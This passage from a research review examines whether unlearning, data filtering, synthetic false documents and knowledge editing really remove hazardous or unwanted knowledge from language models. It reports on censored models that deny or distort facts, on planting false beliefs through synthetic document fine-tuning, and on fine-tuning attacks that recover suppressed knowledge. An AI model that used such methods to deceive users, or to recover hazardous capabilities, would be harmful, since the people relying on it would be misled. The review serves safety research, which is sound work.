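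Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. Recent memories in people are also easier to disrupt than consolidated ones. This gives rival answers no advantage over gradient difference, which removed the birth years about as well, but it does support Deeb and Roger's advice to test removal on facts from pretraining.

### False documents in filtered models

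A developer could also plant false information during pretraining, after filtering out the true information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would make a model harder to retrain than filtering alone would.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering the documents by searching for specialised biology terms. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used only in the final phase of training, sent those documents to a small classifier that judged whether the text concerned hazardous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

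The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, over ten times as much as existing post-training defences could withstand. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to other models. This suppression method pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

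The 10,000-step figure depends on the training settings, and all of these fine-tuning runs used the same learning rate. At the highest learning rate Rosati and colleagues tried, a filtered model from this study scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions after 126 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that many of those questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other models answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. The filtered model's 41% at the start of Rosati and colleagues' test may therefore come more from guessable questions than from surviving knowledge.

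O'Brien and colleagues made the false documents by having Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of a collection of hazard-related papers. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced the specialised content with school-level cell biology until the text was close to nonsense. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of training.

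The false documents slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions. They did not help against the other attacks and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the documents improved on filtering alone.

They were surprised by the higher scores, since false papers should not teach true facts. They suspect that text full of biological language helped the models exploit the guessable questions. They also think that rewriting each paper separately failed to give the models coherent false beliefs. For example, two rewritten papers might contradict each other about the same protein, leaving a question about it with no single rival answer.

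The experiment is also a poor test of retroactive interference because the filtered models had learned few of the true answers before they encountered the false ones. They encountered the true answers only during fine-tuning, so the experiment tests proactive interference instead. It doesn't show how false documents would affect knowledge that a model already has.

Anthropic researchers had tried that on a small scale earlier in 2025. They fine-tuned models on false documents about hazardous topics, and the models almost always gave the false information, even when prompts were designed to bypass their safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues had expected better results partly because of this success. But a model that reliably gives the false answer may still have the true one in its weights.

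### Whether undoing a false answer brings back the truth

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025), in *RESTOR*, tested whether unlearning methods can repair a model that has learned misinformation. They took questions (A) that a model could already answer (B), taught it false answers (C), then trained it to stop giving them. This is also an A-B, A-C design, with an extra step that trains against C. If the model gives B again without being retrained on it, B must have survived the training on C.

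Rezaei and colleagues used 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. Llama 3 8B knew about 66% of these facts. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages that each contained five false facts about one person, such as a wrong country of birth, and each false fact appeared about 60 times. Some versions of the passages also included true facts about unrelated subjects. The researchers trained the model on the passages, then applied NPO or gradient ascent to the same passages without showing the model the correct answers. The table gives the model's accuracy on the original facts.

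| Unrelated true facts per false fact | After learning the false facts | After NPO on the false passages | After gradient ascent on the false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 63% | 49% |
| 1 | 51% | 65% | 42% |
| 3 | 50% | 64% | 35% |
| 5 | 44% | 64% | 38% |

False facts alone lowered accuracy only slightly, but passages that mixed them with true ones lowered it by up to 21 points. Using negative preference optimization (NPO) to make the false answers less likely then restored about nine tenths of the lost accuracy. This is strong evidence that the false answers had mostly hidden the true ones.

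The number of correct answers the model recovered depended heavily on the method. In one version of the experiment, Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the model stopped answering correctly after it learned the false facts. NPO restored the correct answer to 73% of them, and gradient ascent to 21%. Gradient ascent suppressed the false answers, but in 66% of cases the model gave a different wrong answer. An evaluator who had tried only gradient ascent might have concluded that most of the correct answers were gone.

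Rezaei and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The old facts were therefore certain to survive in those weights, although that did not guarantee that NPO could make them usable again. False answers might do more damage if the training changed all the weights, so the result may not extend to that case.

The model also seems to have learned a general tendency to get certain kinds of question wrong. Its accuracy fell even on similar questions about people who did not appear in the passages. Such a tendency may be easier to reverse than hundreds of separate rival answers.

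Recovery also depended on the kind of fact. The model usually regained facts such as a person's citizenship or language, which it had learned well, but it usually did not regain causes of death or awards. Well-learned facts may leave stronger traces. Citizenship and language are also easier to guess from a name, so some of those correct answers may have been guesses.

A messier kind of false training was much harder to undo. Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five famous people, so that every "John" in a passage might become "Nelson Mandela". After training on these passages, accuracy on facts about the five fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the three methods they tried for restoring it raised it above 32%.

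This fits Sun and colleagues' expectation that a large enough variety of wrong answers would eventually remove a fact. But it doesn't show that the facts were removed, because Rezaei and colleagues did not run a relearning test. The methods may instead have failed because they had no consistent false answer to suppress.

### What censored models still know

Some companies have trained their models extensively to withhold or misstate facts, which provides a natural experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often deny or distort facts about politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. They used 90 questions and a list of more than 1,500 facts that a truthful model might mention.

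One of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the facts when the researchers asked each question ten times. After general honesty training, it gave 73%. This training did not cover the sensitive subjects, so it could not have taught the model the missing facts. At least 73% of the facts were therefore still in its weights, and the true share could be higher because a model's answers don't include everything stored there.

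The result shows how much knowledge can survive behind false answers in a commercial model, but it can't separate the effects of rival answers from those of suppression. The models refuse some questions, evade others and give false answers to the rest, and outsiders don't know how the developers trained them to do this. The developers may also have cared only about the models' answers, not what remained in the weights. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which favoured facts that had survived.

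### How deeply a model can hold a false belief

A false answer would be a better safeguard if the model used it consistently. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* using synthetic document fine-tuning, the method behind the Anthropic experiment. A language model first writes a detailed account of a world in which the false claim is true. It then writes news articles, academic papers, textbook chapters and other documents as if they came from that world, and the developer trains the target model on them.

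The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. The web pages were meant to keep the model from mentioning the claim when answering unrelated questions. Some claims contradicted events probably covered in the model's training data, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson's move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others concerned events after that data ended, so they had no old answer to replace.

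Most of the beliefs affected much more than the models' answers to direct questions. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher figure when it wrote code for a smart oven. Most beliefs also withstood four rounds of argument with another model. They weakened only slightly when the researchers told the model being tested that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. False claims given to an untreated model in a persuasive prompt held up much less well under this kind of pressure.

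Unlike Holmes and colleagues' rats, these models carried the new learning into other settings, applying false claims learned from documents in conversation and programming. Slocum and colleagues attribute this mainly to the variety of the documents. Models trained on paraphrases of the same account did not generalise as well.

Claims that contradicted basic science were much less robust. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, not an inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The old knowledge had survived, and a different kind of question could bring it out. The model's activations also differed between such claims and facts it had learned in pretraining.

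Specialised hazardous details may be easier to replace than the law of gravity, because less of the training data supports them. But Slocum and colleagues studied how firmly models hold false beliefs, not whether a determined person could extract the old knowledge. A model can keep a false belief when challenged because it can't easily retrieve the evidence against it, even if fine-tuning would quickly restore that evidence.

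Roger has suggested a stricter test. An evaluator would teach a model 100 false facts, train it to tell truth from falsehood using 50 of them, and see whether it could then identify the other 50. If it could, something in the weights must still mark the false facts as false. He thought the models in the Anthropic experiment would fail this test.

The number of documents is another obstacle. At 40,000 per claim, replacing the answers to Deeb and Roger's 785 hazard-related questions would take about 31 million documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to believe whatever facts its prompt contains, using only 200 to 500 documents per fact. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but models gave them up more easily in argument than beliefs from 10,000 documents about a single fact. Beliefs produced this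 way also depend on the prompt, which anyone with the weights could leave out.

### Replacing the answer with a refusal

Knowledge editing was developed to correct facts in a model, such as the name of a country's president, usually through small, targeted changes to the weights. It therefore teaches the model a rival answer by design. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to replace correct answers with statements that the model doesn't know the answer.

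The study compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods for making Llama 2 7B forget 40 general-knowledge facts from pretraining. The table shows the word overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untreated model scored 0.82. WISE and AlphaEdit are editing methods. DPO is an unlearning method that trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.

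| Method | Forgotten facts | Forgotten facts, reworded questions | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent without a retain term destroyed the model's usefulness. AlphaEdit made the model forget much more than gradient difference did, while preserving slightly more of the other facts. Teaching the model to say it didn't know can't be the main reason, because DPO did that too and was worse than gradient difference at both forgetting and preserving other facts. How a method changes the weights seems to matter more. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts its changes to directions that should leave other knowledge alone.

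The advantage disappeared with facts from invented contracts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. AlphaEdit reduced the model's score on the facts to be forgotten to 0.05, but it also reduced the score on the facts to be retained from 1.00 to 0.25. With gradient difference, the model scored 0.25 on the facts to be forgotten and 0.80 on those to be retained. Deeb and Roger had also found that results on pretrained and fine-tuned facts can differ sharply.

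Two older editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, broke the model when used to change many answers. They worked much better once the researchers merged five questions into one and gave the group a single refusal. Merging is possible because the same refusal suits every question. A developer who wanted a specific false answer to each question could not merge them and would have to make many more edits.

These experiments measured forgetting, not relearning, so they can't show whether editing weakened the old associations. WISE probably doesn't weaken them, because it stores its changes in a side memory and leaves the original weights in place. Anyone with a copy of the model could remove the side memory and get the old answers back.

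### Why skills are harder to replace than facts

A rival answer is easy to define for a fact. If the question asks for a year, any other year can be the rival, and training can teach the model to associate it with that question. A rival is harder to define for a skill, because a skill has no fixed list of questions and the model works out its answers rather than recalling them.

Training a model on wrong answers to some problems may not change its answers to others. For example, there are 8,100 problems that multiply one two-digit number by another. If a developer trained a model on random wrong answers to 1,000 of them, the model might memorise those answers and still solve the other 7,100 problems correctly, because random answers follow no rule that it could apply to new problems.

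A consistent wrong rule would cover every problem, but it could preserve the skill. If the developer trains the model to give one more than the correct product, the easiest way to follow the rule is to multiply correctly and add one, so the training would reward the ability it was meant to remove. Similarly, a model may need to know what working code looks like to write plausible code with a subtle fault in the right place.

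In the closest experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite harmful replies to harmful requests so that they appeared helpful but were thoroughly wrong, then trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on the results. This training was largely ineffective as a defence, whereas circuit breaking worked. They graded replies on both willingness to help and correctness, so the test did not measure skill separately from willingness. They also warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

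They distinguish harmful behaviour that requires precise knowledge from behaviour that requires only a certain style or a willingness to comply. Filtering worked well against the first kind in their biology experiments. One of the two small models was trained on data without toxic and harmful text, but it was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Many dangerous skills probably fall between these categories, since they combine specialised facts with general abilities that a developer wants to keep.

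Other evidence suggests that replacing a skill's outputs mostly leaves the skill in place. Samyak Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive the hidden capabilities. The model in Lee and colleagues' experiment quickly relearned multiplication and division, which is consistent with this conclusion, though that model had not learned a confident wrong method.

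Roger's proposal to falsify the facts behind a skill doesn't require defining a rival skill. It might work for a skill that relies on obscure details, but Slocum and colleagues' results suggest it would be hard for one that relies on widely known facts. Python's syntax, for example, appears in a vast amount of training data, and a model could detect that programs written in the false version don't run.

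Measuring the result would also be harder. A model that could program again after retraining on a few exercises might have recovered its old skill or learned part of it anew. To tell which had happened, the developer would need a control model trained without any code.
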